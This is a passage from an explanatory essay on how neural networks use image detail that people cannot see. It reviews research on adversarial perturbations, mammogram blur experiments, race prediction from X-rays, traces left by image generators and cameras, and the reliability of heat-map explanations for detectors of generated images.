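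Coarse waves have smaller steps, so more of the perturbation survives. In the smooth block used earlier to illustrate JPEG, one of the coarsest waves has a coefficient of −22.6 and a step of 12, so JPEG restores the coefficient as −24. If a perturbation lowers the coefficient by 8, to −30.6, JPEG restores it as −36, so rounding turns a change of 8 into a change of 12.

Maiya and colleagues report that early tests of JPEG compression as a defence were encouraging, but that most used CIFAR-10 and the defence looked doubtful on larger datasets such as ImageNet. This is roughly what one would expect if the perturbations for those larger datasets contain more coarse waves. An attacker who knows that the picture will be compressed can also include the compression in the calculation and look for a change that survives the rounding.

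Maiya and colleagues also object to using such a defence as evidence of what perturbations consist of. A fair comparison would remove the coarse waves too, but they carry much of the information about the label, so the network would fail whether or not removing them also removed the perturbation.

### Do robust networks rely on coarser detail?

Perturbations can have any frequency, but networks that withstand them tend to rely on coarser structure. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023), Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on grey CIFAR-10 pictures and also rewarded it for treating two pictures as similar when the visual cortex of mice responded to them similarly. The smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer rose from an average of 1.3 levels to 3.1.

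The perturbations were also coarser for the network trained with mouse data, with half of their power below about 10 cycles per image, compared with about 14 for the ordinary network. It was also more likely than the ordinary network to classify hybrid pictures by their coarse part.

A second test used recordings from monkeys, a different network and Tiny ImageNet. The smallest successful perturbation grew from 1.9 levels to 2.6, but its frequencies hardly changed, so something other than a preference for coarse detail may have contributed to the improvement.

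Li and colleagues also examined publicly available networks that other researchers had made robust to attacks or to noise and blur, and all of them relied more on lower frequencies. To test whether this reliance itself helps, they trained a network with a fixed blur applied to its input, which made it more resistant to attacks. Wang and colleagues had gained little by smoothing a network's filters after training, when its later layers could no longer adapt.

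Shao, Ren and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a May 2026 conference abstract, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*. They matched networks to recordings from successive regions of the human visual system. Networks matched to later regions relied more on low frequencies and on the middle band that Subramanian and colleagues had found in people. The researchers then gave other networks the same preferences directly, by filtering the training images or adding noise to chosen bands, but none of these networks became more robust to attacks.

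Li and colleagues kept the blur in front of the network during the attack, which weakened every fine perturbation, whereas Shao and colleagues imposed the preferences through training. This difference may explain the disagreement, but the abstract gives no numbers and too little detail to be sure. For now, a preference for low frequencies seems to be common in robust networks but not enough on its own to make a network robust.

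Robustness remains an open problem in 2026. Shao and colleagues still describe convolutional networks as strikingly vulnerable to almost imperceptible changes, even when they recognise objects as well as people do or better. Training networks against attacks or matching them to brain recordings makes them less vulnerable, but not immune.

### Perturbations that influence people

People are much harder to mislead than networks, but they are still somewhat affected. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often work out which label a network had given to a visibly altered or synthetic picture. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people's agreement with the network was weak, and that they seemed to be making educated guesses from clues such as colour. With better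 controls, agreement fell almost to chance.

Elsayed and colleagues blurred the input to ten networks roughly as the eye does, then computed perturbations to natural photographs that fooled all ten at once. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, a size the researchers chose to be noticeable. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

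The control was the same perturbation turned upside down, which kept its strength and texture but almost removed its effect on networks. In the cat and dog test, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the control. In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might have to label a picture of an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog", as either "cat" or "dog". They chose the class that the perturbation favoured more often than chance.

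*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, probably based on the same data. The real perturbation raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the control. Other participants, who had unlimited time, also made more errors with the real perturbation (13.5 per cent against 8.9), though the difference was smaller, so some of the effect may have come from the perturbation covering useful parts of the picture.

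Their later experiments used much smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and set no time limit. Nearly 400 people took part in each. They saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Across the three main experiments, they picked the version that networks also scored higher about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

In the best-controlled of these experiments, people compared two versions of a picture, each altered towards a different class that was not in it. An omelette, for example, might be altered towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. People's choices depended on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so they were not simply picking the cleaner image. With changes of two levels, they chose the predicted version 52 per cent of the time. A network not used to compute the perturbations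 chose it 85 per cent of the time.

The effect at two levels was tiny but statistically reliable. It was far below the usual standard for detection, since Legge and Foley's threshold required observers to be right 79 per cent of the time. So a change that people would not normally notice can probably still influence them slightly. The experiments do not fully prove this, because the main task did not ask people whether they could see the change. In a separate test, the perturbed pictures looked more distorted than the controls, so at least some of the changes were visible.

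*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found far larger effects with perturbations from networks trained to resist attacks. In online tests, 119 people sorted pictures into nine categories. Each picture was about 6 degrees wide and appeared for 200 milliseconds. With the largest perturbations in the main tests, which had an L2 norm of 30, about 90 per cent of answers no longer named the original category. When the researchers designed perturbations to shift answers to a particular new category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. In follow-up tests, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

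Such perturbations are large enough to notice. An L2 norm of 30, spread evenly over the picture, changes every pixel value by about 20 levels. People could still recognise the objects under random noise of this size, but the computed perturbations added visible structure that looked like the new category and changed what people took the picture to show.

Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. This is consistent with the small effects that Veerabadran and colleagues found, because they combined several networks and asked people to compare two versions of a picture directly. Such a comparison can reveal a much weaker influence than asking people to name the object in a single picture.

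## Invisible signals in medical scans, generated pictures and photographs

A skin-cancer classifier approved as a medical device in Europe learned to associate melanoma with the marks surgeons draw on the skin. In an outside test, its false-positive rate rose by 40 per cent, as Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) recount in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*. Anyone can see such marks, and doctors know they are not a symptom. A classifier that uses detail nobody had noticed is harder to judge, because the detail may be a real sign of disease or an accident of one hospital, one camera or one file format. If it is an accident, the classifier will fail elsewhere.

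### Blurred mammograms

Makino and colleagues tested whether networks that read mammograms (breast X-rays) use the same detail as radiologists. They first described the experiment in a 2020 preprint. They used 720 screening exams from New York University's hospitals, covering 1,440 breasts, 62 of them with cancer. Ten radiologists read every exam once and decided whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. For each reading, the researchers randomly chose one of nine blur levels, the lowest being no blur. Five networks, trained on sharp scans, judged every exam at all nine levels.

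The blur multiplies a wave of f cycles per millimetre of breast by

exp(−λ²f²/2)

where λ is the strength of the blur in millimetres. At a strength of 1 millimetre, a wave of one cycle per millimetre keeps 61 per cent of its amplitude and a wave of two cycles keeps 14 per cent. The eight blurred settings ran from 0.17 to 4 millimetres.

Each radiologist saw each exam at only one strength, so the researchers used a statistical model to fill in the missing answers. It gives the chance that a reader calls a breast malignant as

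p = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The four terms stand for the type of lesion (b), the individual case (μ), the effect of the blur on that type of lesion (γ) and the habits of the reader (ν). A negative γ means that blur makes readers less confident that a lesion is malignant. The researchers also measured separability, which is how far apart a reader's answers for cancers and for other breasts lie.

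They analysed two kinds of lesion separately. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium that radiologists often have to zoom in to see clearly. Soft tissue lesions, which include masses and distortions of the surrounding tissue, are larger and less sharply confined.

| Effect of blur | Radiologists | Networks trained on sharp scans | Networks trained on equally blurred scans |
|---|---|---|---|
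| Microcalcifications | Confidence and separability fall | Confidence and separability fall | Both still fall, slightly less |
| Soft tissue lesions | Almost no effect | Confidence and separability fall | Confidence falls less, separability holds |

Blur removes the specks themselves, so it made microcalcifications harder for both radiologists and networks to identify, though in somewhat different ways. Radiologists lost separability under mild blur and then levelled off, while the networks held steady at first and kept getting worse under strong blur. Makino and colleagues concluded in the preprint that radiologists and networks used different fine detail, but in the journal version they call the evidence inconclusive.

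The result is clearer for soft tissue lesions, where blur changed the networks' answers but not the radiologists'. The networks therefore relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not need. A second network design gave the same result.

Pooling the two kinds of lesion would have hidden this. In an invented example, blur lowers radiologists' accuracy by 40 points on microcalcifications and not at all on soft tissue lesions, while it lowers networks' accuracy by 20 points on both. With equal numbers of each lesion, radiologists and networks each lose 20 points on average and seem to depend on the same detail. Makino and colleagues found much the same when they merged their groups. They call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in separate groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

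### Visible detail that radiologists did not use

The radiologists could probably see most of this detail. On a life-sized mammogram viewed from 57 centimetres, waves 4 millimetres long have a frequency of 2.5 cycles per degree (cpd), close to the peak of human sensitivity. Waves 0.4 millimetres long have a frequency of 25 cpd, which people can resolve if the contrast is strong. Radiologists can also zoom in.

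Makino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists noticed simulated blur from movement of 0.4 millimetres or more. Only three of their own eight blur settings are below that value, and they report that their conclusions hold without them. The comparison is rough, because 0.4 millimetres of movement blurs a picture more than their filter does at a setting of 0.4. But their filter goes up to ten times that setting, so the stronger blurs were surely visible. People can therefore see this detail but do not use it, at least for this decision.

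### Was the detail spurious?

The preprint calls the fine detail in soft tissue lesions spurious, but its argument doesn't show this. Radiologists read the blurred scans just as well, so a more robust sign of cancer must exist. The researchers conclude that the fine detail the networks used was not a sound sign, but both signs could be real. Fever is a real symptom of measles even when a doctor can recognise the disease from the rash alone.

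Makino and colleagues' own explanation also involves real anatomy: they suggest that networks rely on a lesion's borders, which blur removes, while radiologists rely more on its bright interior, which blur leaves. Dense breast tissue often hides the borders, so a network that relies on them could fail on patients with denser breasts than those in its training data. If this is right, the borders are a genuine sign, but one that is easily lost. In the abstract, results and discussion of the journal version, Makino and colleagues no longer describe the detail as spurious.

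A second experiment makes the border explanation less convincing. Seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions in each image from 120 exams. The researchers then blurred only the inside of the marked regions, only the outside, or the whole image, and tested networks trained on sharp scans on the blurred images. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside reduced separability about as much as blurring the whole image, and more than blurring the inside. If the marked regions included the borders of the lesions, the networks must also have used other fine detail scattered across the breast. That detail could be a faint sign of disease or unrelated to disease.

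For soft tissue lesions, networks trained on blurred scans separated breasts with cancer from other breasts about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp scans. Most of the original loss for these lesions had therefore come from the unfamiliar look of blurred scans rather than from missing information. For microcalcifications, training on blurred scans helped only slightly, so the fine detail contained information the networks needed.

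These results are based on only 26 malignant microcalcifications and about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. All the exams came from one hospital system, so the experiment cannot show whether the fine detail the networks used would be as useful at another hospital.

### Recognising patients' race from scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan, but the networks used a signal that carried over between hospitals.

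The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the chance that the network gives a higher score for "Black" to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Type of scan | AUC for Black patients, same dataset | AUC for Black patients, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
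| Chest X-ray | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | 0.96 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Mammogram, whole exam | 0.81 | not tested |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | not tested |

The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the recorded diseases 0.61 at most, and breast density combined with age 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. However, when the researchers trained on chest X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the other tests suggest, although a smaller training set could also have lowered the AUC.

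### What filtering the X-rays showed

Gichoya and colleagues also trained networks on filtered chest X-rays to find which spatial frequencies contained the signal. When the filters kept only low frequencies, performance stayed high until the setting fell to about 10, where the pictures were badly blurred. When the filters removed the low frequencies, performance stayed high up to a setting of 100, where the researchers, including the radiologists among them, could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays.

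*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier preprint by the same team, gives results for single bands. The AUC for White patients was 0.94 with unfiltered pictures.

| Filter settings of the band kept | AUC for White patients |
|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 0.86 |
| 25 to 50 | 0.86 |
| 50 to 75 | 0.87 |
| 75 to 100 | 0.85 |
| 100 to 125 | 0.84 |
| 125 to 150 | 0.75 |

Nearly all the bands were about equally useful, so no single filter could remove the signal. Like the ImageNet tests with networks trained on single bands, this result does not show which band an ordinary network uses.

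The settings also have to be converted to physical lengths to judge whether the detail is fine. The preprint's methods section describes them as diameters in the frequency spectrum, so a setting of 100 equals 50 cycles per image. A figure caption describes them as radii, which would make it 100 cycles. The pictures were 224 pixels wide. If such a picture shows 40 centimetres of the body, 50 cycles per image means waves 8 millimetres long, and the finest horizontal or vertical waves the picture can hold are 3.6 millimetres long. Even 3.6 millimetres is hardly finer than the strongest blur setting in the mammogram experiment.

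The high-pass pictures were unrecognisable because they had lost the broad light and shade that gives a chest X-ray its familiar look and because the remaining contrast was faint, not because their detail was small. The authors' failure to recognise them also doesn't show whether people could learn to use the signal, because nobody trained readers on such pictures and then tested them.

Very coarse pictures also contained some of the signal. In the preprint, networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for Black patients from X-rays of 4 by 4 pixels, 0.79 from 32 by 32 pixels and 0.96 from 160 by 160. Networks trained on ordinary X-rays did much worse when tested on blurred ones. The preprint's table gives AUCs between 0.59 and 0.64 for these tests, and its text gives somewhat higher figures. The drop reflects both the loss of detail and the fact that the networks were not trained on blurred pictures.

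### Where the signal comes from

Several parts of the X-ray carried the signal. When Banerjee and colleagues divided the images into nine squares and trained a model on one square at a time, each square in the top row gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 for White patients, while the middle square of the bottom row gave 0.60. Removing any single square made almost no difference.

Some of the cues may be visible to people. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) altered X-rays to change a race classifier's output, and a panel of people then described the changes. When the classifier's probability for Black patients went up, the bones looked more conspicuous and the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs. When it went down, the upper lungs had more volume. A radiologist can see these differences but has no reason to connect them with race. Two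 of the three are near the top of the picture, where single squares worked best.

But visible bone can't be the whole explanation. Gichoya and colleagues limited the brightness of the lightest pixels to remove information about bone density and still got an AUC of 0.96. They acknowledge that some bone may have remained.

Another possibility is that the networks detect how staff took the X-ray. In the 2023 study, patients were positioned so that the X-rays passed through the body from front to back in 75.9 per cent of images of White patients and 68.9 per cent of images of Black patients. This difference is far too small to produce an AUC of 0.98 by itself, but it shows that the images differ in more than anatomy.

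*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether the signal for race lies in the number of pixels at each grey level rather than in any structure. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) links race recognition to the settings used to take the image, and reports that correcting for these settings reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups.

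*RadDiff* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a system that describes, in words, how two sets of X-rays differ. When the system compared X-rays of patients of different races, it found mainly differences in procedure and context, not anatomy, and the paper concludes that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. The comparison can't prove this, because a network may not use the differences the system finds, and a system that works in words will miss cues that are hard to describe.

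Studies of heart scans also suggest that networks do not rely mainly on anatomy to predict race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound in more than one institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) reports that networks predicted race accurately from heart MRI scans, but less accurately from outlines of the heart traced on them. Most of the signal therefore came from the image rather than the shape of the heart.

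Gichoya and colleagues argue against an explanation specific to one hospital because their chest X-ray networks also worked well in others. But hospitals in the same country may use similar equipment and position similar patients in similar ways, so a signal can appear in several hospitals and still come from how staff take images. The networks performed worse on digitised X-rays, though still better than chance. The chest X-ray signal seems to be a mixture of cues, some visible and some tied to procedure, and no study has yet shown how much each contributes.

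### From recognising race to unequal errors

Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze its parameters and trained only a new last layer to predict race. The resulting model reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The original network therefore contained information about race, but this result doesn't show that it used that information to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues go further and write that such models appear to use their ability to predict race to produce different outcomes for different groups, though they add that their study established no new disparities.

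Removing information about race does not reliably make diagnosis fairer. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) tested three ways of preparing chest X-rays, including blacking out everything except the lungs. On X-rays from a hospital not used in training, blacking out these areas lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696. The average gap in diagnosis between racial groups barely changed (0.078 before, 0.079 after). Cropping the images around the lungs reduced the racial signal less but narrowed the gap slightly, to 0.068.

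Unequal errors can also arise later, when a doctor or a program turns a score into a yes or no. Suppose a model's scores are 0.1 higher in one group than in another, for healthy and sick patients alike. The model ranks patients equally well within each group, so the AUC is the same for both. But using the same threshold for both groups will label more healthy people as sick in the group with the higher scores.

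*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found this pattern in chest X-rays. It compared 299 models built on encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The encoders had been trained in different ways, except for one that had only random starting values. None of the models had a significant race difference in AUC in either of two hospitals, but the false-positive rate differed significantly by race in 259 models in one hospital and 140 in the other. Training the encoder on reports that named the patient's race made little difference, with a median gap of 10 percentage points compared with 9 for reports that left it out. The encoder with random starting values also had a gap of about 9 points, so the gap does not seem to depend on an encoder having learned about race in earlier training.

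### Traces of image generators

Generated pictures can contain a fine pattern that comes from the generator rather than the scene. Many generators start from a small array of numbers and double its width several times. One common method inserts a zero between neighbouring values, then fills the gaps with a trained filter. Inserting the zeros turns a wave of u cycles in a row of N values into two equally strong waves, of u and N − u cycles. In a row of 64 values, a wave of 3 cycles gets a copy at 61 cycles. The average brightness, which has 0 cycles, gets a copy at 64 cycles, a pattern that alternates from each pixel to the next.

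The filter has to remove these copies. Weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 cancel the copy of the average brightness exactly, because every new pixel receives a total weight of 1. If training ends with weights of 0.48, 1 and 0.5 instead, the filled-in pixels receive a total weight of only 0.98, and an even grey area at level 128 alternates between 128 and about 125. On a screen seen at 94 pixels per degree, these stripes are at 47 cpd and far too faint to see. Enlarged eight times, they are at about 6 cpd with a contrast of roughly 2 per cent, and a viewer could probably see them in a smooth area.

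Two 2020 papers, one by Durall and colleagues and one by Frank and colleagues, traced unusual frequency spectra to this enlarging step in generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators of the time. The signal did come from the generator, and a simple classifier could use it. But it was a fault in particular designs that developers can correct, and Durall and colleagues proposed doing so by training generators to match the spectrum of real photographs. A detector that depends on such a signal may therefore fail on the next generator.

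It may also fail when someone saves the picture as a JPEG. In a smooth block, the stripes in the example have a main coefficient of about 9. At quality 75, the JPEG step for this wave is 31, so the coefficient rounds to zero and the stripes largely disappear. At quality 90, the step is 12, so the coefficient rounds up to 12 and the trace becomes slightly stronger. In a textured block, the trace adds to existing waves and only occasionally changes the rounding, so weak evidence of it may remain across the whole picture. Resizing moves the stripes to other frequencies or averages them away. Pictures shared online have often been both resized and saved as JPEGs.

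### When the file format gives the answer away

A detector can also score well just by recognizing JPEG compression, without learning anything about generators. Real photographs are usually collected as JPEG files, because cameras and websites use that format, while researchers may save generated pictures without lossy compression. Only the real pictures then have faint borders every 8 pixels and lose some of their finest detail.

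*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to such biases in datasets for detecting generated images. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that differences in JPEG compression can make evaluations of detectors misleading. The format is a spurious feature because it predicts the label almost perfectly within the dataset, but anyone can change it by saving a generated picture as a JPEG. A detector that relies on the format would then classify that picture as real, and it would classify a photograph stored without compression as fake.

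Resaving every picture as a JPEG does not fully remove the difference, because the photographs have then been compressed twice and the generated pictures only once. Suppose the first compression rounds a coefficient to multiples of 20 and the second to multiples of 12. Values of 20, 40 and 60 become 24, 36 and 60, so 12 and 48 hardly ever occur, though they occur normally after a single compression with a step of 12. A detector could learn to recognise photographs by these gaps. A dataset is fairer if the generated pictures get the same mix of compression and resizing that the photographs had before any shared processing.

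The same problem affects tests of robustness. If a detector's accuracy falls after recompression, it may have relied on a real trace of the generator that JPEG erased, or on the file format itself. It helps to test both photographs and generated pictures at each JPEG quality, and to count missed generated pictures separately from photographs wrongly flagged as generated. A detector that has lost the generator's trace should miss more generated pictures, whereas one that relied on the format will also change its answers on photographs when their format changes.

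### Camera and processing traces in photographs

Networks can pick up such traces without training on fake pictures. Ramos and colleagues examined 47 encoders that other developers had already trained for general use. They processed ImageNet photographs in several ways, froze the encoders, and trained a simple classifier to identify each photograph's processing from an encoder's output.

The classifiers were most accurate with encoders that had learned to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP. With these encoders, they could distinguish six levels of JPEG compression, three amounts of sharpening or three amounts of resizing with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time for compression and 33 per cent for the other two. The method used to calculate new pixels during resizing was the hardest to recognise, although classifiers using the best encoders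 still did well above chance.

Traces of the camera were weaker. The researchers collected more than 350,000 photographs from Flickr, with the camera details stored in the files. People photograph different things with different cameras, so a network might guess the camera from the subject. To prevent this, the researchers hid the middle 95 per cent of each picture, after which encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet objects. They also made sure that no photographer had pictures in both the training set and the test set. With every caption-trained encoder, a classifier could still identify the camera's maker more than 20 per cent of the time, and with some more than 30 per cent, compared with 11 per cent by guessing.

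To measure the effect on classification, Ramos and colleagues gave each test photograph the most common label among the ten training photographs most similar to it, according to the encoder. They controlled which training photographs had the same processing as the test photograph. Suppose two photographs of the same class have a similarity of 0.70, two of different classes have 0.60, and matching JPEG quality adds 0.15. If only the photographs of other classes match the test photograph's quality, their similarity to it rises to 0.75 and they outrank those of the right class. Classification becomes easier than it should be if only the right class matches.

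In the experiments, accuracy changed considerably for some encoders when processing was correlated with class. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. When processing was assigned at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all images were processed identically. Processing traces therefore do little harm in a well-mixed collection, but they can mislead a classifier when one class comes mostly from one source, as in a dataset for detecting fake images where the real photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are uncompressed.

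In a second test, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone from 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject among pictures of other things. Every encoder did worse when those pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph than when they came from the other type. Accuracy could fall from almost 100 per cent to below 85 per cent.

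Ramos and colleagues describe the traces as often imperceptible, but they did not test this with viewers. Strong JPEG compression is easy to see, and pictures from an old camera and a new phone may differ visibly in noise and sharpness. The encoders therefore retain some differences that people would usually notice but ignore when naming the object.

The traces were weakest in encoders trained without labels or captions. Developers usually make heavy random changes to the colour, blur and cropping of the training pictures, and train these encoders to give all versions of a picture a similar output. When Ramos and colleagues trained a caption-based encoder with and without such changes, the output of the version trained with them contained less information about how a picture had been processed. They suspect that sensitivity to these traces explains why frozen encoders such as CLIP are useful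 for detecting generated pictures. If so, training that makes an encoder less dependent on the camera and file format could also make it worse at detecting generated pictures.

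## Explanations that point to detail people cannot see

An online shop that refuses a refund because a customer's photograph looks generated may have to justify the decision on appeal. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that a detector gives only a single score, which a moderator can't present as a reason. Developers therefore often add a heat map, a coloured overlay that is brightest where the picture contributed most to the score. But if the evidence is a trace too fine or too faint to see, people who look at the brightest area will see nothing unusual there.

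### What a heat map shows

If a classifier only adds up weighted pixel values, each pixel contributes its value times its weight. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so a heat map can only approximate its contribution. Some methods calculate how strongly the classifier's score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Grad-CAM combines the signals in a late layer of a convolutional network, where each value corresponds to a large area of the picture. For a transformer, attention maps estimate how much information from each patch reaches the output. Other methods cover one part of the picture at a time and record how much the score falls.

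The software then stretches the results to fill the colour scale. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, give a common formula for this:

M′ = (M − M_min) / (M_max − M_min)

where M is the estimated importance of a pixel and M′ is the value on display. Suppose a generator has left the same faint trace everywhere, and each patch adds between 0.98 and 1.02 units to the score. The formula turns 0.98 into 0 and 1.02 into 1, so the heat map has dark and bright areas although every patch mattered about equally.

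A heat map also shows only where the evidence is. If a cat's ears are bright, the viewer can guess that their shape mattered, but if the cheek of a generated face is bright, the reason could be its colour, its outline or a pattern two pixels wide. An attention map has one value for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so it can't show a pattern that small.

### Steering a network towards visible features

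Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars propose changing the network instead of the heat map. Under their human perceptibility principle, developers should steer networks towards features people can perceive. If a network uses none of the perceptible features that separate the classes, no accurate explanation of its answer can point to anything a person can see.

They suggest removing invisible features from the pictures, varying them at random during training so that the network learns to ignore them, or penalizing their use in the loss. All three methods need visible features that separate the classes, because a network that ignores invisible detail can do no better than chance when the classes differ only in that detail.

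The experiments used a bilateral filter to remove fine detail. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours of similar brightness. Faint texture averages out, but a strong edge stays sharp because the pixels on its far side get little weight.

### Striped faces and a white square

The first experiment used 20,000 pictures of faces, each 224 by 224 pixels. In half of them, the researchers darkened regularly spaced rows of pixels by 10 per cent and put a white 15-by-15-pixel square in a random place. A small vision transformer learned to separate altered from unaltered faces without error, but its attention maps were bright mostly on the face and the background, not on the square. A network trained on smoothed pictures was right 99.8 per cent of the time, and its maps were bright on the square.

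The researchers measured how well the maps overlapped with each feature, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training pictures | Overlap with the striped area | Overlap with the white square |
|---|---|---|
| Not smoothed | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Smoothed | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The scores for the square are good evidence that the network's reliance shifted. The scores for the stripes are much weaker evidence, because the striped area covers more than 99 per cent of the picture, so the overlap nearly equals the average value of the heat map. A map of random values between 0 and 1 would score about 0.5.

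Wang and colleagues conclude that networks find high-frequency features easier to learn. But the stripes were in all 196 patches of the picture, while the square touched at most four, so the network may have preferred the stripes because they covered more of the picture. Comparing the stripes with a coarse pattern that also covered the whole picture would have been a fairer test.

The stripes may also have been visible. Around mid-grey, their contrast is about 11 per cent. If every other row is dark and the picture is 10 degrees high, the stripes have a frequency of 11 cycles per degree, and most people could probably see them. If the picture is only 3 degrees high, the frequency is 37 cycles per degree and the stripes are much harder to see.

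### Real and generated faces

The main experiment used photographs of faces and faces generated by StyleGAN, whose pictures differ from photographs at high frequencies. The researchers trained one transformer on ordinary pictures and another on smoothed ones.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 99.97% |
| Smoothed | Smoothed | 98.57% |
| Ordinary | Smoothed | 50.00% |

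These figures are consistent with a test set of 3,000 pictures on which the original network made one mistake and the new one made 43. The new network's heat maps were often bright on things a person might notice, such as odd teeth and mismatched eyes or earrings.

The original network probably relied mainly on fine detail, but the fall to 50 per cent is weaker evidence of this than Wang and colleagues take it to be. The network had never trained on smoothed pictures, and unfamiliar input alone can lower accuracy a great deal, as the filter tests on ImageNet showed. A score of exactly 50 per cent also suggests that the network gave every picture the same answer, since random guesses on 3,000 pictures would typically miss 50 per cent by almost a percentage point. Smoothing may have made all the faces, real and generated, resemble one class.

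It is also unclear how much the new network relies on visible features. The filter reduced the difference between the two spectra but did not remove it. People are much worse at this task than the network. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested people on single faces from StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator. Participants were right 57 or 58 per cent of the time before a short lesson and about 68 per cent afterwards. A network that is right 98.57 per cent of the time on similar faces may combine visible flaws better than people do, but it may also use traces that people miss.

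The researchers then showed 84 people generated faces with a heat map from each network and asked which map was closer to their own idea of why the face was fake. Each person judged 20 faces. Sixty-nine people chose the new network's maps more often, 13 chose the original network's more often, and two chose each equally often. Afterwards, 73.2 per cent felt they had become better at recognising fakes, but the survey didn't test whether they had, since every picture in it was fake.

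The new maps also explain a different network. If a company used the original network to make decisions but showed its customers the new network's heat maps, it would be giving them reasons that played no part in those decisions. If it used the new network for both the decisions and the heat maps, the reasons could be genuine, but accuracy would be about 1.4 percentage points lower.

### Deleting the most important pixels

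Researchers often check a heat map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest. If the map is right, accuracy should fall faster than when they delete the same number of pixels at random. After deleting 20 per cent of the pixels, Wang and colleagues found approximately these accuracies:

| Network | Highest-ranked pixels deleted | Random pixels deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary pictures | 99% | 50% |
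| Trained on smoothed pictures | 50% | 75% |

The original network hardly needed the pixels its own heat map ranked highest. The researchers' explanation is that a generator's fine trace runs through the whole face, while the highest-ranked pixels lie close together. Deleting those pixels removes roughly a fifth of the patches and leaves the trace intact in the others. Random deletion removes about 51 of the 256 pixels in every patch, so no patch keeps the trace intact.

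Random deletion also adds fine detail, because each missing pixel leaves a sharp dot. A network that depends on the highest frequencies may fail because of these dots, whether or not the original trace is still there. In measured spectra, random deletion changed the high frequencies far more than deleting the highest-ranked pixels did, which supports both explanations.

The researchers conclude that the usual deletion test doesn't apply to the original network's heat map, which can only indicate a feature of the whole picture. If so, the map's bright and dark areas are misleading, because an accurate map of evenly spread evidence would be almost uniform. A viewer would learn very little from such a map.

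Kuturin and colleagues use a stricter test on detectors of generated product photographs. They accept a heat map only if deleting the areas it ranks highest lowers the detector's score more than deleting those ranked highest by a map made without the detector, such as random values or a blob in the middle. With one detector, which called 96 of 100 partly edited pictures real, none of the maps did better than random. With a better detector, 12 of 17 methods beat random values on edited pictures, but only eight did on fully generated ones, where the evidence has no single location. Attention maps did well on both kinds of picture, while no version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage on either.

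Even a map that passes may not be accurate, because the score may fall merely because a picture with holes in it is unfamiliar.

### Should people trust a classifier they cannot check?

Wang and colleagues expect networks with understandable explanations to be more trustworthy. Put as an argument against classifiers that use imperceptible detail, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. People should trust a classifier only if they can check its reasons.
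2. They can check a reason only if they can perceive the feature it refers to.
3. This classifier relies on features people cannot perceive.
4. So people should not trust it.

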